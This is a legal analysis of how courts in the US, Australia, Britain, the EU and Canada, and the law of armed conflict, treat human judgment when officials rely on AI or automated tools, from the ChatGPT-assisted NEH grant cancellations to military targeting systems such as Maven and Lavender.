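Challengers to an agency decision rarely get this much evidence. The government argued that the plaintiffs should get only the agency's own file, as is usual when the claim is that a decision was arbitrary. In a September 2025 docket note, reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judge replied that this was primarily a free-speech case, so the plaintiffs could demand further documents and question witnesses. Their lawyers then asked Fox under oath what he thought ChatGPT meant by DEI. If the plaintiffs had claimed only that the decision was arbitrary, they could still have insisted on a complete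 file, but the 1941 *Morgan* ruling would probably have kept them from questioning officials.

Some evidence was permanently lost. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. McDonald had set his to disappear after "a matter of days", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the companion case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. McMahon refused to penalise the government for the loss, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of court.

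Fox's prompt and ChatGPT's answers survived because he had kept them in a spreadsheet. Ticked boxes would have told the plaintiffs much less.

### What the judge decided

McMahon ruled against the government on free speech, equal protection and lack of legal authority.

On free speech, she held that NEH grants support the recipients' own expression, not a government message. The government may choose priorities for future grants within limits Congress sets, but it may not take back a grant because it dislikes the viewpoint it sees in the project. She found that the government had cancelled 1,057 grants because it had identified them as DEI-related. She held that it had also acted unconstitutionally by singling out grants for their association with the Biden administration.

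The equal protection ruling concerned classification by race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. It covered both Fox's keyword list and ChatGPT's rationales. In hundreds of those rationales, the only reason for the label was the project's connection with a particular group.

The ruling on authority comes closest to the personal-judgment requirement. Congress gave NEH's chair control over its grants, and no statute gave DOGE any power over them. McDonald testified that he had made the final decisions. The judge did not believe him, partly because of his email to Fox and partly because he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. She called his name on the letters "a fig leaf". So an official's signature does not make a decision the official's own if somebody else made it.

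However, Fox and Cavanaugh, not a computer, had displaced McDonald. If McDonald had freely chosen to run the prompt himself and adopt the answers, there would have been no unauthorised decision-maker. The plaintiffs could still have relied on the judge's view that the statute does not permit mass cancellations on criteria Congress never adopted, but a court would have had to decide separately whether adopting ChatGPT's answers counted as exercising judgment.

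The judge did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, although the facts look like a clear failure of reasoned decision-making and her order about the record quoted *State Farm*. In July 2025 she had preliminarily found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed under the Act, but only to the extent that this claim rested on the free-speech violation.

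By May 2026 the judge had two reasons not to decide the claim. Ruling for the plaintiffs on it would not have given them anything more, and two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had made it doubtful that she could hear it. Those orders suggest that at least some challenges to cancelled grants under the Act are really contract disputes, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court. The Authors Guild conceded that the orders appeared to rule out its claim in her court, but kept the right to argue the point on appeal. The case therefore does not establish that a one-line question to a chatbot is an arbitrary way to choose which grants to cancel.

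The judge declared the cancellations void and ordered the government to withdraw the letters. She did not order it to pay out the money.

### Blaming ChatGPT

The government suggested that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT, since Fox had used the tool only to bring out how a grant might relate to DEI. McMahon compared this argument to the comedian Flip Wilson's line that the devil made him do it. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Fox called those answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a case in which he had disagreed with a DEI rationale and let the grant continue.

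She gave the same answer to the equal protection version of the argument. Once the government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". Fox had admitted that he did nothing to make sure ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race. The point about adopted classifications is probably the most useful part of the opinion for later cases, because it does not depend on the failures in the rest of the process and would apply to a careful agency too.

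The judge also treated the rationales as showing why ChatGPT had classified each grant as it did. That inference is less secure, because the prompt required the yes or no before the explanation, and a language model writes its text in order. Unless ChatGPT did some unseen reasoning before answering, the explanation could not have led to the answer. Her conclusion still holds, because it depends on the government's reason for cancelling a grant. Fox had put the rationales into the lists and defended several of them under oath. Asked about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, in which Black Americans were killed during Reconstruction, he agreed that it was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race."

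### How much difference ChatGPT made

ChatGPT may have changed few of the outcomes. If 1,057 of the roughly 1,477 grants on the lists carried a DEI label, about 420 did not. DOGE spared about 40 grants in total, so even if all of those were unlabelled, it still cancelled around nine in ten of the grants without a label. McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate". A "no" from ChatGPT therefore gave a grant little protection, and the tool mainly supplied a written reason for cancellations that were likely anyway.

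The case is also a poor test of whether AI can help an agency reason well, because the people involved were not trying to reason well. Fox's keyword searches were at least as crude as the prompt, and he and Cavanaugh would have judged the same short descriptions, without the applications, if ChatGPT had not existed. The closest comparison is with the NEH staff, who had rated many grants "not applicable" that ChatGPT then labelled DEI. But the staff knew the agency's work, and they were rating how closely each grant related to DEI, while ChatGPT had to say whether it related "at all". Nobody tried giving a model the full applications, a definition and the criteria in the statute, and having staff check its answers. The judgment does not rule that out, and current models could read every application.

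ChatGPT did make the process faster. Within about three weeks of their first meeting at NEH, two people who had read none of the applications had a list with individual reasons for large numbers of grants. Writing those reasons by hand would have taken much longer, and the writer might have noticed mistakes such as counting a Dutch colonial house as DEI. The spreadsheet made it look as if somebody had considered each grant separately. McDonald did not know where the rationales came from, so he had less reason to distrust all of them than if Fox had told him.

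### The appeal

The government appealed on 6 July 2026 to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, whose account of the case runs to August 2026, mentions no stay of the judgment. On 5 August the trial judge, who evidently expected the recipients to get their grants, ordered the government to hold back 2.5% of the grant money for possible lawyers' fees, because nothing might be left for the fees once the grants were paid.

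If the Second Circuit rejects all three of McMahon's grounds, the undecided claim of arbitrary decision-making will matter again, as will the question of which court can hear it. Other courts are still working on that question. In August, another federal appeals court blocked a mass freeze on grants by several agencies but said it could not force them to pay (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). McMahon had said she would wait for the Supreme Court to rule on the merits before deciding the claim. In November the justices declined to hear a dispute over cancelled research grants at the University of California (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*), but a refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so it doesn't settle the question for her.

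## When a human decision counts as human in other legal systems

In the humanities grants case, an official's signature did not make the cancellations that official's decision, because two other people had chosen which grants to cancel. Courts outside the United States have considered cases in which a machine prepared the outcome and an official approved it without much thought. Australian judges have looked for a mental process behind the decision. Judges in the European Union look at who or what actually influenced the result, and Canadian judges look mostly at whether the written reasons address the evidence. The same cursory approval can be lawful under one of these tests and unlawful under another.

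### A letter that decided nothing

Joseph Pintarich filed four years of Australian tax returns late. By November 2014 he owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer named Celantano spoke to both men, then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter said the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out and later could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from a bank and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office decided to waive only a very small part of the interest.

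Pintarich argued that the office had already waived the interest in 2014 and could not decide again, but the Federal Court of Australia rejected this by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Justices Moshinsky and Derrington thought the letter naturally meant that the lump sum would clear the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Because Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, there was no decision, whatever the letter meant. He had even believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The two judges accepted that this result might seem unfair, but expected such cases to be rare.

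Justice Kerr, dissenting, doubted that such cases would stay rare as agencies automated more of their work. Kerr would have considered whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. In Kerr's view, the officer had made a decision, just as an officer does who dictates a letter, gets back a garbled version and signs it unread. Otherwise an agency could disown its own letters because its computer sent something different from what its officer had in mind. Australia's highest court, the High Court, refused to hear a further appeal, as Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

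A requirement of personal judgment usually protects the person affected by a decision. Here the agency used the requirement against him, relying on its own officer's inattention to get out of what looked like a promise. The American *Morgan* rulings normally stop challengers from questioning officials about their thinking, but here Celantano's testimony about his own state of mind was decisive. The majority's rule therefore favours agencies. An agency that regrets a letter can call the officer to testify that nobody thought about it, while a citizen who wants to escape an unfavourable letter needs the same evidence from the agency.

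The judges did not decide whether Pintarich could have enforced the letter as a contract or as a promise he had relied on. He raised those arguments only on appeal, which they held was too late.

### Giving a program a state of mind

Parliament can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's output counts as a decision. Australian legislation contained 46 such provisions by 2024, according to Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to a Senate committee. They considered the latest one, which concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), unprecedented. The scheme had about 774,000 participants in March 2026 (Parliamentary Library, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). The amending Act received assent on 20 August 2026, and its automation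 rules were due to start seven days later (abilityNEWS, 2026).

The chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme may now arrange for a program to take action that involves exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The law treats what the program does as the chief executive's own action for all purposes. This looks like a fiction, since the chief executive forms no view of the individual claim. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the thinking is supposed to happen beforehand, because the chief executive must issue a decision tree before a program makes any evaluative decision. The tree lists circumstances that always lead to a yes and others that always lead to a no, and any other case goes to a person. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a computer to detect, and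 the chief executive must be satisfied that the tree matches how he or she would decide. In the department's example, a program approves a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan.

So a human exercises judgment once, in advance, about types of case. This seems adequate for routine equipment claims, but it appears to rule out a language model that weighs each claim on its merits, because the outcome has to follow from the listed circumstances. It is also hard to reconcile with the rule against fettering, under which officials with discretion must not apply a policy so rigidly that they stop considering the individual case. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) tells agencies that Senate committees will check automation provisions for this defect.

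Before the law passed, Brennan and colleagues argued that programs should generally not exercise discretion unless the result clearly benefits the person concerned. They also considered the main safeguard weak, because the chief executive can replace a program's wrong decision but cannot delegate that power and does not have to consider requests to use it. They expected backlogs. The department responds that people keep every right of review they would have against a human decision.

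The Act does not solve the problem raised in *Pintarich* for officials who use software only as an aid. The department explains that an agency needs no special legal authority to use a program that only helps an official decide or sends a notice. If an NDIS official sends an AI-drafted approval without reading it, and no formal arrangement covers the program, the reasoning in *Pintarich* implies that the official may still not have made a decision.

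Australia has no general law on automated government decisions. A royal commission recommended one in 2023 after "robodebt", a scheme that wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money. An independent member of parliament introduced a bill in September 2026, but the government is developing its own safeguards and so is unlikely to support the bill, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

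### A duty to find out about the software

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Judges treat this as a non-delegable duty about process, so the public body must itself consider equality seriously and with an open mind before it acts.

The Court of Appeal applied this duty to facial recognition in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The police had scanned people's faces in public places in Cardiff and compared them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who believed the cameras had scanned him twice, challenged the practice. The force defended it partly on the ground that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but the court held that this did not meet the duty. Although people misidentify faces too, an officer might catch some wrong matches. But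 these checks did not show whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data for commercial reasons. The court found the refusal understandable but held that the force still had to satisfy itself about bias, either directly or through independent testing.

On this ground the force lost because it had not tried to find out whether the software was biased. The judges did not find that it was. The force also lost on privacy and data protection grounds. *Bridges* therefore requires a public body to think about a tool when choosing and deploying it, and a human check at the end of the process cannot make up for a failure to do so. But a force that commissioned a proper test, considered the results and went ahead despite some bias might well have had due regard, although it could still face a claim for discrimination.

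### Real influence over the result

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. The word "solely" seemed to let organisations avoid the rule easily by putting a person between the machine and the outcome.

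The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in the *SCHUFA* case (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would not have to.

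Brennan and colleagues reason similarly about a planned NDIS assessment tool. As they describe it, staff would interview each person but could not change the funding plan the tool generated. They could only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. The agency said this was not an automated system, because trained assessors would conduct the assessments. Brennan and colleagues replied that involving a human reduces automation "only if the human has real power over the outcome". A court following *SCHUFA* would probably agree.

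Outsiders can partly check compliance with an influence test by counting how often people depart from the machine's advice. But when the tool is good, a low rate of disagreement is weak evidence that people are approving its advice without review. Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of cases and an attentive reviewer catches every error. This reviewer would still have a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of agreeing with the system in all of 50 cases. A reviewer who approves everything unread would have the same record. To tell the two reviewers apart, an auditor would need many more cases or some deliberately wrong recommendations.

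Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This test must take into account, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act does not specify how long a reviewer must spend or what they must read, though ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Organisations may now make most solely automated decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

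Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them. Overseers may still never use these powers. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the digital omnibus have postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as credit, hiring and public benefits to 2 December 2027.

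### Explaining the decision

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every computational step would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, the company must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

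The requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" excludes after-the-fact rationalisation. A company could ask a language model to justify a low score, but even a plausible justification would not satisfy the court unless it matched how the scoring system had worked.

Article 86 of the AI Act extends the idea beyond solely automated decisions to those that humans formally take. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Article 14, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027 either.

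Canadian courts also rely on explanations, mainly the reasons the official gave. Immigration officers process applications with Chinook, a Microsoft Excel-based tool that displays information from each file. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains that Chinook also gives officers ready-made reasons for refusal, which they can adapt. The immigration department maintains that Chinook contains no AI and does not recommend decisions, according to *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026).

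In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that software had made the decision. Justice Brown found that a visa officer had made it. Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but called its use "irrelevant" because an officer had decided and the court's job was to review the decision for fairness and reasonableness (quoted by BC Injury Law). Holding otherwise, Brown wrote, "would elevate process over substance" (quoted by CILA, a Canadian immigration lawyers' group).

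Later applicants have done better by challenging the officer's reasons than by challenging the software. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant lost for lack of evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were mostly boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond set aside the refusal because the reasoning was illogical, but did not object to boilerplate as such. In *Mehrara* (2024), the Federal Court of Canada found the refusal unreasonable because the officer had not dealt with detailed evidence about the applicant's study plans. The court rejected the argument that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, but cautioned that routinely deleting the material Chinook generates may not be best practice. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, still regards *Haghshenas* as the leading authority and notes that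 applicants must prove the software's effect but often cannot get the information to do so.

*Akbar Pour Shandiz v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration*, decided in February 2026, shows how much a court can infer from reasons alone, though the case involved no dispute about software. A restaurant manager from Iran wanted to take an MBA in Toronto, and her family's company had promised to make her director of operations if she completed it. The officer wrote that her motivation did not seem reasonable and that the company's letter lacked detail. The officer's notes did not mention her six-page study plan, which appeared to supply that detail. Justice Thorne held that when reasons omit evidence that contradicts them, a court may infer that the officer did not review it. The government's lawyer suggested that the officer might have found the study plan too vague, but Thorne refused to add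 that reason afterwards, much as an American court would under *Chenery*. The application had already been refused twice, and Thorne sent it back for a third decision.

### One refusal under each test

A hypothetical benefits officer opens an AI-drafted refusal, skims it for 20 seconds and clicks "approve", as she does with 99% of drafts. The draft discusses every document the applicant sent. Under the majority's test in *Pintarich*, she has probably made a decision, because she meant to refuse the claim and did so. The majority required the decision-maker to reach a conclusion but did not say how much thought that takes. Under *SCHUFA*, the AI system's recommendation probably counts as an automated decision, so the GDPR's restrictions and safeguards apply. A Canadian judge would probably uphold the refusal, since the reasons respond to the evidence and the applicant cannot show what the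 software did. Under *Bridges*, if her employer never checked the system for bias, it may be in breach whatever she did.

Now suppose she studies the file for an hour, reaches her own view and writes two vague sentences. The refusal is hers under *Pintarich* and *SCHUFA*, but a Canadian court might well set it aside. Canadian judges in effect enforce an analysis requirement, and they infer from the text whether the officer met it. That inference was fairly reliable when officers who ignored a study plan usually left it out of their notes too, but a language model will mention the plan whether or not the officer has opened it.

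## Precautions before a military attack

Unlike a visa denial, an attack cannot be reversed, so the law of armed conflict places many of its duties on the people who prepare one. The main list is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive, and call off an attack if new facts show it would be unlawful.

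Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the Protocol. But in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, the law professor Jensen (2020) describes the precautions in the treaty article's second paragraph as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

The duties to take precautions before an attack are mostly process duties. A commander who took every feasible precaution may have acted lawfully even if the attack killed civilians nobody could have expected to be there. Bombing a warehouse without checking what it was breaches the duty to verify, even if the warehouse turns out to have held rockets.

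### What "feasible" and "reasonable" mean

Several parts of Article 57 require only what is feasible. A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations, and many states read Article 57 the same way. A patrol under fire may have only a few seconds and a pair of binoculars. Planners who choose fixed targets weeks before a war can compare satellite photographs, request new ones and send doubtful cases to a specialist, so the same duty requires much more of them.

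Feasibility also depends on the tools people have, so AI can raise the legal standard as well as help people meet it. If software can check a list of 1,000 targets against public maps overnight, a commander who has it but doesn't use it will struggle to argue that the check was impractical.

Courts and military lawyers judge the decision from the position of a reasonable commander with the information available at the time. The best-known precedent concerns Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered the destruction of much of the far north of Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his army. The pursuit never came. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that the destruction might look unnecessary in hindsight, but acquitted him on that charge because, given what he knew, he could honestly have believed it was necessary.

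The standard doesn't excuse a commander who avoids finding out. In the *Galić* case (2003), about the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. An unread warning in a targeting database probably counts as available. It is less clear whether an AI system's error rate does if nobody has told the commander what it is, but a commander can ask for it before relying on the system, much as the British court in *Bridges* expected a police force to find out whether its cameras were biased.

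### The system's part and the commander's part

The US military plans attacks in a targeting cycle of six phases, from setting objectives to assessing the results. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, finds that decision-support systems play a growing part in this cycle, particularly in the phases for developing targets, comparing the available weapons and carrying out the mission. The main US system is Maven, made by Palantir. In a talk reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer described how US forces used Maven in 2026. The system combined radar signals, imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested directions of attack and munitions.

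Constant care, the broadest duty in Article 57, covers military operations generally, so it applies before anyone has chosen a target. A system like Maven can help by keeping a current picture of where civilians live and work. The commander still has to decide what goes into that picture, who updates it and how often anyone tests the system. Militaries have traditionally put much more effort into studying the enemy than studying civilians, so a system that draws on their files will probably hold better data on a radar station than on a nearby school.

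These systems have attracted most attention for their use in verification. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides verification into stages. Someone decides which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets, chooses a method for sorting individuals into those classes, and selects the features it will use. After the sorting, someone has to identify and locate the particular person or object. Mistakes can occur at any stage, and Wolf argues that attackers must take precautions at all of them. Most discussion has focused on the human operator at the final stage, who can't easily spot a bad choice of features that someone else made months earlier.

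### What a confidence score leaves out

Suppose a developer tests a system on 1,000 known fighters and 1,000 known civilians. The system flags 900 of the fighters and 10 of the civilians, so 900 of its 910 flags, or about 99%, are correct. The developer programs the screen to show "99% confidence" beside every flagged name.

An army then runs the system on 100,000 men in a town where 2,000 are fighters. With the same error rates as in the test, it flags 1,800 fighters and 980 civilians, so only about 65% of the flagged men are fighters. The percentage is this low because the town has 49 civilians for each fighter, while the test had one.

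Even 65% overstates the chance that a particular strike would hit a lawful target. Suppose that one in ten of the men the developer counted as fighters had a purely civilian job in the same organisation, and that the law protects them from attack. The figure then falls to about 58%. If phone data also places a man at the correct address only nine times out of ten, the chance that a strike on that address would hit a lawful target falls to about 52%. This assumes that the errors are unrelated and ignores the small chance that somebody else at the address is a fighter.

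A second check can help a lot if it is independent. For example, an analyst who uses a different source might confirm as fighters nine in ten of the flagged fighters and one in ten of the flagged civilians. The list would then shrink to 1,620 fighters and 98 civilians, so 94% of those left would be fighters. But if the analyst uses the same phone records that caused the system's errors, the analyst may repeat those errors and confirm nearly all of the 980 civilians as fighters.

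Article 57 does not specify how sure a commander must be. Other articles of the Protocol require attackers, in case of doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a building such as a school is not in military use, but they don't give a percentage either. A commander who sees "99%" on a screen may feel no doubt, even when the true probability is close to 50% and a commander who knew that would have to stop.

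Few accuracy figures for real systems are public. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and that Air Force Times repeated, put Maven's overall rate of correct identification at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Current versions may well be much better. The gap between the two Maven figures still matters, because a commander planning a strike in fog needs the rate for fog, which an overall average does not show.

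### Choosing weapons and weighing harm

The next duty is to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics. Software has helped with this for decades by calculating blast radii and estimating how many civilians a given bomb would kill. A planner can quickly compare a small bomb at night with a large one at noon, and the commander then decides whether the small one would be enough. The estimates often omit secondary explosions and longer-term effects, such as deaths after a strike cuts off a hospital's power. And if a system ranks the options by how soon a unit could strike, the least harmful one may be ranked low.

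The proportionality rule requires attackers to refrain from any attack expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A system can estimate the deaths, but weighing them against the military advantage is much harder because there is no common unit for a child's life and a destroyed bridge. Suppose two strikes would each be expected to kill five civilians. One would destroy a rocket launcher about to fire on a city, and the other an empty truck. Only the first strike has much chance of being lawful, even though the estimated deaths are the same. In its commentary on the Protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) leaves commanders a fairly broad margin of judgment and tells them to rely on common sense and good faith.

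US forces used to work with a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from a more senior officer. In some operations it was reportedly 30. The value determined who had to approve a strike and did not change what the law allowed. But an officer who can approve 29 deaths without asking anyone may start to think of 29 as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018. Dorsey worries that AI systems will entrench the same way of thinking, faster and on a larger scale.

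Despite this worry, commanders need estimates, because they cannot weigh a strike's expected deaths against its military gain without some idea of how many people it will kill. A system that also scores the target's military value and combines the two numbers poses a greater danger. Someone must have decided how to weigh civilian lives against military gains, and the commander may not know what weighting the system uses or who chose it.

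Finally, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This duty lasts as long as they can still stop the attack, which for many missiles means until launch. An AI system can monitor live video and alert the crew when a family walks into the target building, but the alert is useless unless it reaches someone with the authority and time to stop the strike. Faster planning can also make this duty less effective, because it leaves less time for new facts to emerge between choosing a target and hitting it.

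### Whether a person must do the weighing

Jensen argues that Article 57 does not require human judgment. On this view, the rules "prescribe a particular analysis that must be completed", and machines may one day complete it as well as people or better. Jensen is writing about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, but the argument applies even more easily to a decision-support system, because a human approves its output.

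Jensen supports the argument with an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot flies to a target that other people have chosen. Clouds hide it, so the pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system, and does no legal analysis. Militaries regard such attacks as normal. The example shows that the person who releases the weapon need not be the one who did the weighing. But in Ekelhof's account a team that included a lawyer had reviewed the target beforehand, so the example doesn't show that the weighing can be done without humans.

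The ICRC reads the same rules as requiring judgments by the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, but it accepts AI systems that help combatants make those judgments. Dorsey similarly argues that humans are ultimately responsible for obeying the law and so must keep their capacity to judge each situation in context. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, whom Jensen quotes, argue that a person who presses "fire" when a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not exercising human control in any real sense.

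The wording of Article 57 supports each side in part. It places the duties to verify, to choose careful means and to refrain from excessive attacks on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These must be people, because a machine cannot owe a legal duty. The clauses on constant care and on cancelling attacks name nobody. The first, for example, provides only that such care "shall be taken". So the drafters could write a duty without naming its holder, but they named one for the three duties that involve the most judgment.

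But identifying who owes a duty does not settle how much of the work they must do themselves, and neither does the drafting history that Jensen recounts. Switzerland and several other countries complained that the phrase might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. Most delegations wanted the phrase anyway, so that the rule would also cover close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide. The delegations were arguing about which ranks should bear the duty. They surely assumed that a human would do the reasoning, but in the 1970s they had little reason to consider whether to require that.

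The duty to "do everything feasible to verify" targets looks like an analysis requirement, because people have always verified targets through scouts, photographs and other people's reports. But a commander who approves an AI-generated target file without reading it can still breach this duty. If there was time to read the file, and reading it might have revealed an error, the commander did not do everything feasible.

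The duty to "refrain from deciding" on an excessive attack applies to attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm. The text does not require the person deciding to have formed that expectation, although the duty sounds more personal because it governs the decision itself. If a reasonable commander would have found the expected harm acceptable, an officer who approved the strike without thinking does not seem to have breached this clause. But that officer complied by luck and would have approved an unlawful strike just as readily. The most natural reading is that whoever approves an attack must be in a position to recognise when to refuse, and may leave much of the supporting analysis to a machine. This reading requires more of the human than Jensen does and probably less than the ICRC does.

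Governments were also divided when they discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in 2019. Greece and Germany thought the law required some human control over selecting and engaging targets. The United Kingdom argued that direct human involvement in every detailed action might be neither practical nor desirable, and preferred safeguards throughout a weapon's development and use. Paul Ney, then the US Defense Department's general counsel, said the same year that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". Dorsey points out that those talks covered only autonomous weapons, not decision-support systems, which advise a human. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general, which gave governments and researchers a forum for discussing decision-support systems.

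### Very short reviews in Gaza

The most detailed public account of such a system in use is an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. As Wolf summarises it, a system called Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and proposed anyone above a threshold as a target. An officer then checked only that the person was male, since the groups had no known female operatives. A second system, Where's Daddy?, tracked the man and alerted operators when he got home, where the military then attacked him.

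One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and according to the article, Lavender had a known error rate of about 10%. Israel disputes the account, describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It maintains that analysts verify targets independently, just as they would without AI. Wolf uses the article only as an illustration and does not assume it is accurate.

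If the report is right, the check did almost nothing to verify targets, because it removed women whom the system had flagged by mistake but none of the wrongly flagged men. With a 10% error rate, about 100 of every 1,000 people flagged would belong to neither group. The reported practice of striking men at home would also make the proportionality question harder, because their families were likely to be there.

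A 20-second review is not unlawful in itself. If other analysts had already spent hours on the man's file, using sources Lavender did not, a quick final look could be enough. But if Lavender's rating was the only real evidence, a 20-second review could hardly count as doing everything feasible, since the target would be at home all night. The two accounts differ mainly on what happened before the officer looked at the screen, and an outsider cannot establish that without the files.

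### The school in Minab

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using AI to find targets before the war with Iran. After strikes in Iraq and Syria in early 2024, its chief technology officer said machine learning had helped identify the targets. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, says this was the first such public statement about individual US strikes. Reports of up to three civilian deaths followed, and a later US review admitted one civilian casualty. Dorsey also lists American operations against the Houthis in Yemen and the Red Sea among the reported uses of decision-support systems.

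On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyiba primary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Within a week of the strike, the US government's initial assessments indicated that American forces were responsible, but it had not formally accepted blame by July, according to CNN journalist Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

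The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), shows that workers had added separate entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. People briefed on the preliminary US investigation said that Central Command had used coordinates based on outdated intelligence (WRTV, *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*).

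Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to ordinary human error. Cohen's sources said that in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, senior commanders had, for the sake of "expediency", bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date.

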